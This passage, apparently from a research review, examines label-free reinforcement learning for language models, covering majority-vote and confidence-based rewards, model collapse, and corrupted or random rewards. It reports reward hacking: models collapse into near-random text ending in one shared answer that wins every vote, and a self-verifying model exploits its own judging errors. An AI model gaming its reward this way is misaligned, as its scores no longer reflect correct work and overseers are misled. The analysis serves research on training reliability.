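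These results don't require a key, but they also don't involve correct answers. A perfectly sharpened model gives the output that its self-reward scores highest, and the theorems don't imply that this output is right. Different self-rewards can also favour different answers. Suppose that forty rationales lead to "jump up", each with probability 0.01, and three lead to "bark", each with probability 0.10. Sharpening by the probability of single outputs leads to "bark", while majority voting leads to "jump up", which has a total probability of 0.40 against 0.30. Knowing which self-reward to trust requires evidence about correctness.

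When Huang and colleagues drew 50 samples and selected the most probable, accuracy was higher than with ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but not always higher than with greedy decoding. Sometimes more samples made the results worse, either because the model was weak or because the highest probabilities went to short outputs with little reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on outputs selected this way raised its accuracy relative to greedy decoding by 19% on MATH, but by only 2% on GSM8K. For these training runs, they had picked combinations where the selection already worked well, which they could only know by checking against reference answers. Answer keys therefore influenced the choice of experiments, although they didn't supply the training signal.

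For comparison, Huang and colleagues checked whether any of the 50 samples matched the reference answer, and in nearly all cases at least one did. They note that this criterion "does not fit into sharpening framework" because it relies on external knowledge of the correct result. By the same standard, STaR's filter isn't sharpening either, even though the mathematics for a single prompt is so similar. The comparison shows how much a perfect selector could improve accuracy, but some of the tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 attempts are almost certain to include the right option by chance.

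### The generation-verification gap

Sharpening theory takes the link between self-reward and correctness as a premise. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, propose a way to measure it. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of a model $f$, and let a second model $g$ score its outputs. These scores determine a weight for each output, such as 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, or the exponential weight from the update above. Write $f[w_g]$ for the distribution that results from multiplying $f$'s probabilities by the weights and rescaling. The generation-verification gap is

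$$\operatorname{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w_g])-J(f).$$

When $g$ is the same model as $f$, the gap is the improvement available from the model's own judgment, before any loss in training.

For a single prompt, let $u$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\operatorname{gap}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_f(w,u)}{\mathbb E_f[w]},$$

so the gap is positive exactly when higher weights tend to go to correct outputs. The dog example follows directly. With weights of 2 and 1, the key's gap is $0.21/1.3\approx+0.16$, and the vote's is $-0.12/1.4\approx-0.09$. These are the changes to "bark" in the first row of updates in the table.

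An error-free key is the best possible verifier in this framework. If $p$ is above zero, keeping only correct outputs raises accuracy on the prompt from $p$ to 1, a gap of $1-p$. A verifier that is right somewhat more often than chance also produces a positive gap, and in principle the model itself can be that verifier.

STaR checks a model's outputs against the answer key, although Song and colleagues count it among the methods in which a model verifies its own outputs. In their notation, STaR uses the true utility $u$, not the model's estimate of it. This matters because the model's estimate can have the wrong sign, and calculating the gap requires $u$. Training without a key is therefore possible, but measuring whether it will help still requires some correct answers.

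A small number of labels may be enough. Song and colleagues remark that even if a verifier's scores correlate negatively with correctness, a small labelled set could be used to tune a parameter that reverses their effect. This works if the scores are misleading in the same direction on most prompts. But majority voting is right on some questions and wrong on others, so a single parameter that corrected the wrong answers would also spoil the right ones. A complete answer key avoids this problem because it has a separate answer for each question.

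The gaps Song and colleagues measured vary greatly between tasks. On 4-by-4 Sudoku, Qwen-2 72B generated correct solutions 8.8% of the time, and filtering by its own judgment added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, although checking a finished grid is much easier than solving one. On GSM8K, the gap fell to nearly zero after two or three rounds of self-training. Accuracy measured by pass@k at large $k$ also fell, possibly because the models failed to recognize rare correct answers, which an answer key would accept. On Natural Questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41% of the time, and filtering by its own judgment changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For factual questions like these, the key supplies facts that the model can't reliably recall and doesn't recognize when it produces them.

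## Experiments that remove the answer key

The most direct way to measure what an answer key contributes is to train without it. The usual substitute is a majority vote over the model's own samples, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 for choosing among a model's answers. Zelikman and colleagues suggested using the winning answer in place of the key in STaR. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, also from 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues tested such training on a large scale by fine-tuning a model on its rationales that ended in the most frequent answer.

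Training of this kind raised accuracy, but most early methods stopped after a single round, according to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025). It also seemed to have a ceiling. If the labels come from the original model's vote and never change, the model can learn to give in one attempt the answer it used to give most often, so its accuracy should end near its original maj@k. The reinforcement-learning methods of 2025 and 2026 mostly take a new vote from the current model at every step, so the labels can improve or get worse as the model does.

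### Voting on the test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a benchmark's questions without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and a program picks the most frequent final answer. A GRPO update then uses 32 of these responses, with a majority-vote reward of 1 for each response that matches this answer and 0 for each that doesn't. After 10 to 80 passes through a mathematics benchmark, depending on its size, Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy on the same questions.

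The table shows single-attempt accuracy in per cent, before and after training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a sample of the MATH dataset, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
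| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% means about eight more correct answers. Results also depend on the model, and Mistral-Nemo gained ten points on MATH-500 but fell from 0.8% to 0 on AIME 2024. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, a majority vote among near-random answers carries little information, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its accuracy on the others, so it did more than memorize its own majority answers.

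The trained models also beat the supposed ceiling. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy over 16 samples. He and colleagues later repeated the comparison with up to 1,024 votes per question. The original vote levelled off at about 37% for the 1.5B model and 51% for the 7B model, while the trained models reached 48.9% and 68.1% in single attempts. (They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to those of Zuo and colleagues on AMC.)

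Part of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest, an oddly small gap if difficulty was what held it back. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. The model had apparently learned to finish and state an answer. Majority voting can teach this without the correct answers, because a response that never reaches an answer doesn't match the most common answer.

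On AIME 2024 the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were the ones a key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When the vote is wrong, most wrong responses still differ from the winning answer and correctly receive 0. Suppose a share $m$ of the responses gives the wrong majority answer and a share $c$ gives the correct one. The vote then misjudges exactly these two groups, so

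$$\text{reward accuracy} = 1 - m - c.$$

The original model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses, which kept $m$ small.

However, high reward accuracy doesn't guarantee that right answers are rewarded. If 10 of 64 responses share a wrong answer, 3 are right and 51 are scattered across other wrong answers, reward accuracy is 80%, but only the 10 responses that share a wrong answer are rewarded. Each of them gets a GRPO advantage of about +2.3, while the three right responses get about −0.4, the same as the scattered ones. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds in *From the Inside Out* that the Lucky Hit is a major reason why this training converges quickly and then stops improving.

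They also measured how far the vote falls short of the key. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B went from 59.1% to 80.4% with the vote and to 90.8% with the real answers. On AIME 2024, it went from 7.5% to 22.1% with the vote and to 62.7% with the real answers. Training with the vote therefore gave two thirds of the key's gain on the easier benchmark and about a quarter on the harder one. In the runs with the key, the model trained on the answers to the test itself and could memorize them, so 62.7% is an upper bound that ordinary training would not reach. Zuo and colleagues made the same comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and found the two curves close together.

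### Held-out questions and template answers

Shafayat and colleagues used the same reward, which they called self-rewarded training, but tested mainly on questions outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,000 problems from MATH, on 919 older AIME problems, and on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems. The test score was the average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

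At its peak, accuracy under the vote was roughly double the original with each training set. With MATH and the older AIME problems, the vote matched the gold reward within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, accuracy under the vote rose about as fast as under the gold reward for 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while accuracy under the gold reward continued to rise slowly. The vote's peak on DAPO was about 75% of the final accuracy under the gold reward. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar decline.

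After the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues found that the outputs were nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This strategy is optimal under the majority-vote reward. If every response ends in the same number, all responses agree and each receives a reward of 1, without the model having to solve any problem.

One remedy was to take the vote once, from the original model, and keep those labels for the whole run. This made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to the usual version. Giving the same template answer to every question no longer earns a high reward, because the stored labels differ from question to question. In the runs on DAPO, updating the labels brought little benefit and made collapse possible, whereas Zuo and colleagues attribute part of their success to labels that improve during training.

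Another remedy, training only on the easiest third of DAPO, prevented collapse over three passes and reached accuracy comparable to that of gold-reward training on the full set. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems the model can become consistent more easily than it can become correct.

### The vote and the key on the same model

He et al. examined the decline more systematically. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, once with the gold reward and once with the majority-vote reward. Each training step used 64 problems with eight responses per problem, and the GRPO objective had no KL penalty. They tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 with 32 attempts per problem.

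Early in training, the majority vote matched or exceeded the answer key on all three tests. The elicitation reading predicts this, since a signal that used no reference answers worked as well as one that used 17,000. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. The key's advantage in this experiment was therefore mostly that training could continue past this point.

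To check whether better settings would prevent the decline, He and colleagues varied the temperature, the number of responses per problem, the KL penalty and the size of the mini-batches into which they split each batch for updates. With a mini-batch size of 1, the model collapsed within 20 steps, because most updates then used rewards computed from an outdated version of the model. A KL penalty delayed the decline by only about 40 steps. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for the full pass through the data with eight or fewer. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

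It may seem odd that more votes should do harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error that help to explain it. The sampled majority may differ from the model's true favourite by chance, and the true favourite may be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the probability that a response is right. The chance that a vote among $m$ responses misses the true favourite is at most

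$$\exp\!\big(-2m(\rho-\tfrac12)^2\big),$$

which shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. But if $\rho$ is 0.4, the true favourite is the wrong answer. A vote among 15 responses then gives a wrong label about 79% of the time, and a vote among 65 about 95% of the time. Extra samples remove the accidents that would sometimes have rewarded the right answer.

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit and that engineering can only postpone it. The evidence is strong for the models they tested, which had at most eight billion parameters. Larger models did not do better. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an 8B model from another family collapsed about 40 steps before its 3B version. This is compatible with Zuo and colleagues' earlier finding that bigger models gain more from voting, because Zuo and colleagues used small test sets in their runs, while He and colleagues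 trained on thousands of problems.

### Confidence and entropy as rewards

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare. Several other methods score a response directly by the model's confidence when generating it. He et al. tuned and compared five self-rewards, again on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO-17k.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches the most frequent one | Slow decline |
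| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Responses became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the written tokens | Repetitive text |

These failures follow from the formulas. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, but for a hundred tokens with probability 0.95 each it is only 0.006. A short guess can therefore score higher than a longer rationale, even if the model is more certain of every token in the rationale. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but favors repetition. Once a model has repeated a sentence a few times, the next repetition is almost certain, so padding a response with repetitions raises its average.

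Changing the number of responses or the mini-batch size had little effect on self-certainty, which neither collapsed nor improved the model much in those tests. The claim that every self-reward ends in collapse is therefore a little too strong, though a reward can be stable because it changes the model very little.

The same pattern seems to hold for programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) evaluates four certainty-based rewards on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, and reports that reducing uncertainty helps at first but then risks reinforcing incorrect solutions. Majority voting is harder to apply to code because two programs can do the same thing with different text. The paper lists measuring equivalence between programs and adding a small amount of ground truth as future work.

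### How a collapse unfolds

The collapse on a single question begins with agreement among the responses. When "jump up" won every vote on the dog question in the previous section, its share of the responses, and therefore the average reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.96 in five full updates. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle as a "false-popular" answer gaining vote share over the rounds.

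Next, the correct answer disappears from the samples. At the start, with "bark" at 30%, the chance that none of eight responses includes it is about 6%. That chance rises to 15% after one update, 31% after two, and 83% after five. From then on, even a perfect key would rarely help, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this stage, and notes that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority.

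Reward and accuracy now move in opposite directions. The Lucky Hit effect also fades, because it depended on wrong answers being scattered. As the wrong majority answer's share $m$ approaches 1, reward accuracy on the question, $1-m-c$, approaches 0. Once the sampled answers to each question all agree, reward accuracy across the dataset equals the share of questions whose majority answer is right.

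Yang, Xia and colleagues measured the first part of this process in Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. The majority ratio, the share of responses that give the most frequent answer, rose much faster under voting than under the gold reward and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125 and had not fallen by the end of their graph.

The theorem of He and colleagues also predicts a plateau if each question keeps its first majority answer. Questions with a correct majority would end at 100% and the others at 0%, so overall accuracy would settle at the original maj@k, which is usually above the original single-attempt accuracy. Accuracy can fall below its starting point only if some questions lose their correct majority. This can happen through the template answers that Shafayat and colleagues found, because all questions share the same parameters and the model can drift towards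 one answer that wins every vote. Shared parameters also let models beat their original vote when a good habit spreads across questions.

One could try to catch the process early without labels. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window* tracks two quantities for each question. If $n_t(a)$ of the $K$ responses at step $t$ give answer $a$, and $\hat y_t$ is the majority answer, the match rate and the flip rate over the last $W$ steps are

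$$\mathrm{MR}_t=\frac{\max_a n_t(a)}{K},\qquad \mathrm{FR}_t=\frac1W\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbb 1(\hat y_s\neq\hat y_{s-1}).$$

A falling match rate or a rising flip rate shows that the label is unstable. But a match rate near 1 and a flip rate of 0 are equally typical of a question the model has mastered and one where it keeps giving the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues note that a wrong but decisive majority looks highly reliable and generally can't be identified without external supervision. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to majority voting, which discards minority answers that may include the correct one. Keeping those answers preserves information, but deciding which one to reward still requires some other signal.

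### Single problems and small datasets

To see whether early gains come from corrected errors, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems for 100 epochs, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome mostly followed whether the response with the highest reward tended to be correct.

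They then trained on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, again one at a time, and tested the model on the two problems that had improved in the first experiment. The model's answers to both went from wrong to right, although it had not trained on either problem in these runs. This shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another. But the test problems were favourable choices, since the earlier runs had already shown that higher confidence leads the model to the right answer on them. A problem on which the model is confidently wrong would be a harder test.

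Whether training with the majority-vote reward collapsed depended on the number of problems. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems from DAPO-17k remained stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the 32- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds gave the same results. He and colleagues suggest that a small dataset leads to local overfitting, while a large one forces a change in the model's general behaviour. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Test-time training is safer for the same reason. When they trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, then held steady.

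In the most surprising run, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems selected because the model's majority answer was wrong, with more than 40% of 64 responses agreeing on it. At first, one or two majority votes per training step were right, and after 100 steps none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. Since almost every positive reward went to a wrong answer, the gain can't have come from information about the right ones. Training must have strengthened something that right and wrong responses have in common, such as finishing the solution in the expected format. This weakens any argument that labels must be good because test scores rose.

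### Problems that the model writes itself

In the experiments described so far, people wrote the questions. R-Zero removes that human input too. As He and colleagues describe it, one model proposes problems and another solves them, and the majority vote among the solver's responses serves as the reference answer. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver is about 50% confident, and drops when the proposer repeats itself.

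The 50% target helps learning, because GRPO gets the strongest signal from an evenly divided group, but it makes the labels less reliable. The winning answer is much more doubtful when half of the responses agree than when nearly all do. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems to keep agreement at one half, so the accuracy of the pseudo-labels should fall over the rounds while the level of agreement stays the same. Measuring agreement alone would not reveal this decline, and there is no answer key to check against because the proposer's problems are new. In their survey, Yang and colleagues warn more generally that models, problem generators and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines.

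### Letting the model check its own work

He and colleagues also tried using the model's own judgment as the reward. The task was Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. After writing an expression, the model received a second prompt with a list of checks and answered true or false, which determined the reward. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others.

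Both models ended well above those trained on trajectory-level entropy. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the model started to exploit its own mistakes as a judge, then recovered and stayed above 0.5. True accuracy rose throughout. Self-verification therefore avoided the usual collapse, at least for the length of these runs.

He and colleagues present this as a case of external reward, because checking an expression is much easier than finding one. However, the model under training checked the expressions itself, without a calculator. A Countdown question contains everything needed for the check, namely the numbers and the target. For a competition problem, by contrast, checking a proposed answer can be as hard as solving the problem. The method also depended on the wording of the verification prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-tuned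 version learned with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

### Where labels come back in

"Label-free" usually refers to the reward, but labels can still influence a method's results, most clearly through the choice of when to stop training. The majority-vote reward continues to rise during a collapse, so it can't be used to find where accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a labelled validation set to decide when to stop, and show that 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, is enough. That is a small number of labels, but the doubled accuracy and the 75% figure for DAPO are peak results, and the peak can be located only with answers.

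Researchers also use labels to choose settings. He et al. tuned each self-reward separately and judged the results by benchmark scores and label accuracy, both of which require an answer key. Zuo et al. report failed runs on AIME 2024 with a different temperature and batch size. Entropy stayed high in these runs, and a user can measure entropy without answers, so a user without a key might avoid some bad settings. It is less clear how that user would find the best ones.

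The answer key can also enter through the selection of problems. Shafayat and colleagues selected the easiest third of DAPO once by the original model's pass rate, which depends on the key, and once by how often the majority answer occurred, which does not. Both selections prevented the collapse, so this gain doesn't depend on the key.

He and colleagues propose the Model Collapse Step as a quick test of which models will benefit from ordinary RLVR. It is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% in a majority-vote run. Across seven models, it correlated strongly with the gains from the gold reward. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test needed 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The training uses no answer key, but finding the collapse step requires one, because reward accuracy is defined as agreement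 between the vote's rewards and the gold rewards. He and colleagues nonetheless list the test as requiring no ground truth.

A model may also have seen the answers before the experiment began. If its pretraining text included a benchmark's problems and solutions, a vote could recover memorized answers. Both He and colleagues and Wang and colleagues mention such concerns, which are most serious for Qwen models on MATH-500 because those problems had been public for years. Training on another model's outputs can have a similar effect. In the comparison by He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its reward accuracy above 0.8, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to almost zero by step 200. The stable model had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards.

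Some gains hold up reasonably well under all these checks. The LLaMA and Mistral models that Zuo and colleagues trained improved by 5 to 18 points on AMC and MATH-500. The number of passes was preset, and there is less reason to suspect memorization than for Qwen. Shafayat and colleagues needed no labels to choose a stopping point when they trained with stored votes or on problems on which the model's answers often agreed. They used only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but one of their three tests, AIME 2025, took place after that model's release. On large datasets, the vote closely matches the key only in the early phase, and a user needs some labels to know when that phase is over. The longer runs by He and colleagues contradict the claim by Zuo and colleagues that their method enables "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets".

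## Experiments that make the answer key wrong

Replacing the answer key with a vote changes both how many rewards are wrong and which ones. To separate these effects, researchers can keep the same training loop and deliberately corrupt the key's labels, which lets them control the error rate and the kind of error.

The dog question shows how much these corruptions can differ. A researcher could flip individual rewards, so that one response ending in "bark" receives 1 and the next receives 0. Changing the key's entry to "jump up" would reward every "jump up" in the group. Setting each reward by coin toss would ignore the answers altogether. Researchers call all three noise, and much of the disagreement about how much noise training tolerates comes from treating them as the same.

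### Wrong labels in a shared update

He and colleagues' theorem follows a single prompt, but real training adds up the gradients of many prompts before it changes any parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, study this sum. For a batch of $B$ prompts with $n$ responses each, the update under a reward $r$ is

$$G(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i(r),\qquad g_i(r)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_{ij}\,\nabla\log\pi(o_{ij}\mid x_i),$$

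where the advantage $A_{ij}$ is the reward of response $j$ minus the mean reward of its group. (Their training runs also divided by the standard deviation, which barely affects the measurements below.)

In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt, and the other prompts caused the rest. Wilson and colleagues took 76 prompts from the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base for which the majority answer was wrong. The majority-vote update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them, by a first-order estimate.

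To compare a corrupted update $\tilde G$ with the gold update, they split it into two parts:

$$\tilde G=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp,$$

where $E_\perp$ is at right angles to $G_{\text{gold}}$. The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that the corrupted one fails to deliver. $E_\perp$ is the misdirection. With $R_\perp=\|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

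$$\cos(\tilde G,G_{\text{gold}})=\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+R_\perp^2}}.$$

Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, which more training steps can offset. Misdirection moves the model away from where the correct key would have led it.

Independent flips shrink the expected update but don't change its direction. If a program flips each reward with probability $\varepsilon<1/2$, a reward of $r$ becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$ on average. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)G_{\text{gold}}$. With 30% of rewards flipped, it is 40% as long as the gold update. Any single batch also contains random deviations, but these are independent across prompts and average out.

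A wrong entry in the key is a different kind of error, because it affects every response to a question at once. It can still cancel across questions. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts have wrong labels. Write $s_e$ for the typical size of the sideways error on such a prompt and $s_g$ for the typical size of one prompt's gold gradient. Let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between the errors, or the gold gradients, of different prompts, where 0 means unrelated. Wilson and colleagues prove that

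$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Unrelated errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. The sum of vectors that share a direction grows in proportion to their number and eventually becomes larger. Suppose $s_e=s_g$, $\rho_g=0.02$ and 30% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, $R_\perp$ is 0.22 with 256 prompts and 0.06 with 4,096. If the errors are as aligned as the gold gradients, $R_\perp$ is 0.35 with 256 prompts and stays above 0.30 however large the batch.

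The errors of majority voting were almost unrelated from one prompt to another. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the gold gradients of two prompts was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The corresponding averages for the vote's errors were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a purely random reward.

### Same error rate, different errors

A plain cosine understates how well a corrupted reward matches the key, because even two gold updates computed from different prompts agree only partly. Their cosine ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 across models. Wilson and colleagues therefore divide the prompts into halves $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$ and calculate

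$$X=\cos(\tilde G^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{gold}}^{\mathcal B}),\quad Y=\cos(G_{\text{gold}}^{\mathcal A},G_{\text{gold}}^{\mathcal B}),\quad Z=\cos(\tilde G^{\mathcal A},\tilde G^{\mathcal B}),\quad c_\infty=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

Sampling noise lowers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by factors that cancel in the ratio, so the corrected cosine $c_\infty$ estimates how closely the two updates' directions would match in an unlimited batch. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and a negative value means the corrupted update points away from the gold one. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance. For majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, $c_\infty$ is $0.834/\sqrt{0.842\times0.831}\approx0.997$.

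The table compares rewards on the same responses from that model.

| Reward | Share of rewards that differ from gold | $c_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips chosen by response length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips chosen by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips chosen by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
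| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |

The length rule took the reward away from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest wrong ones, so its errors push towards shorter responses on every question. At an error rate of 20%, the update had almost lost the direction of the gold update, which random flips had preserved. At 31%, the cosine between the two updates was negative. Errors perpendicular to the gold update can only shrink the cosine towards zero, so the component along the gold update must have reversed.

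This rule is an extreme case that nobody would produce by accident, because applying it requires knowing which responses are correct. More natural preferences did much less damage. An off-the-shelf reward model, which favours certain kinds of response on every question, reached 0.982 even though its errors were more aligned across prompts than the length rule's. Alignment determines whether errors cancel out over a large batch, but the damage also depends on their size.

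For majority voting, $c_\infty$ was within error of 1 on all five models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families. The comparison covers only prompts that drew both right and wrong responses, which were 164 of the 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the rest, the answer key produces no update, but majority voting often does. With all 256 prompts included, $c_\infty$ was 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the length of the gold update. The value for 30% random flips is less certain than the others because those updates were too noisy for Wilson and colleagues to report an interval.

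### Gold training still ends ahead

Agreement at each step doesn't guarantee that two training runs produce the same results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with the gold reward and once with the majority vote, using the same prompts at every step. After 20 steps, maj@64 on MATH-500 had risen from 0.747 to 0.845 with the gold reward, but only to 0.772 with the vote. Single-attempt accuracy rose by similar amounts, 26.2 points with the gold reward and 23.7 with the vote. The vote mostly made the model give its usual answers more often, while the gold reward also changed more of those answers from wrong to right.

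The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After training with the vote, the majority answer was correct on 13 of these, or about 20%, compared with 7% from resampling alone. The training used none of these problems, so the corrections had to come from training on other questions.

It isn't clear why the gold run finished ahead. A batch of 512 prompts did not close the gap, so misdirected single updates are probably not the cause. Small errors may accumulate. The average cosine similarity between the vote's errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold gradients, and the sum of the vote's errors grew slightly faster than a random walk. The runs lasted only 26 steps, on one model, and uncertainty in the vote run's outputs rose sharply after step 15. They provide little evidence about the collapse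 that other researchers saw after hundreds of steps.

Wilson and colleagues also found that labels lose value as the model changes. At step 20, majority votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (33% correct against 35%), but delivered only 63% of the gold update, against 98% for fresh votes. Shafayat and colleagues had found that stored votes made long training runs more stable, so there may be a trade-off between signal strength and stability.

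### Random rewards on Qwen models

By the formula for random flips, a flip rate of 50% reduces the expected update to zero, so the model should learn nothing from a reward decided by coin tosses. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nonetheless reported large gains from such a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a large set of mathematics problems, and changed only the reward.

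| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most frequent answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won the vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The results in the table, where the answer key appears to add about 8 points over a random reward, did not carry over to other model families. OLMo2 models improved significantly only with the gold reward, and the incorrect and random rewards nearly always failed to help Llama models. Shao and colleagues also reran the test-time method of Zuo and colleagues on ten models. It consistently helped the Qwen models but often did not help the others, while Zuo and colleagues had reported better results for Llama.

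Shao and colleagues trace part of the Qwen result to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training with spurious rewards, 60.9% of its MATH-500 responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. During that training, the share of responses containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Prompting the model to write code also raised its accuracy, which supports the explanation.

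A coin-toss reward doesn't favour code, so something else must have increased its use. In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to GRPO's clipping. Suppose clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% in one update. A token with a probability of 0.90 can never reach that limit, because its probability can't exceed 1. A token at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Clipping therefore restricts upward moves for rare tokens more than for common ones, and over many random updates this can strengthen what the model already tends to do.

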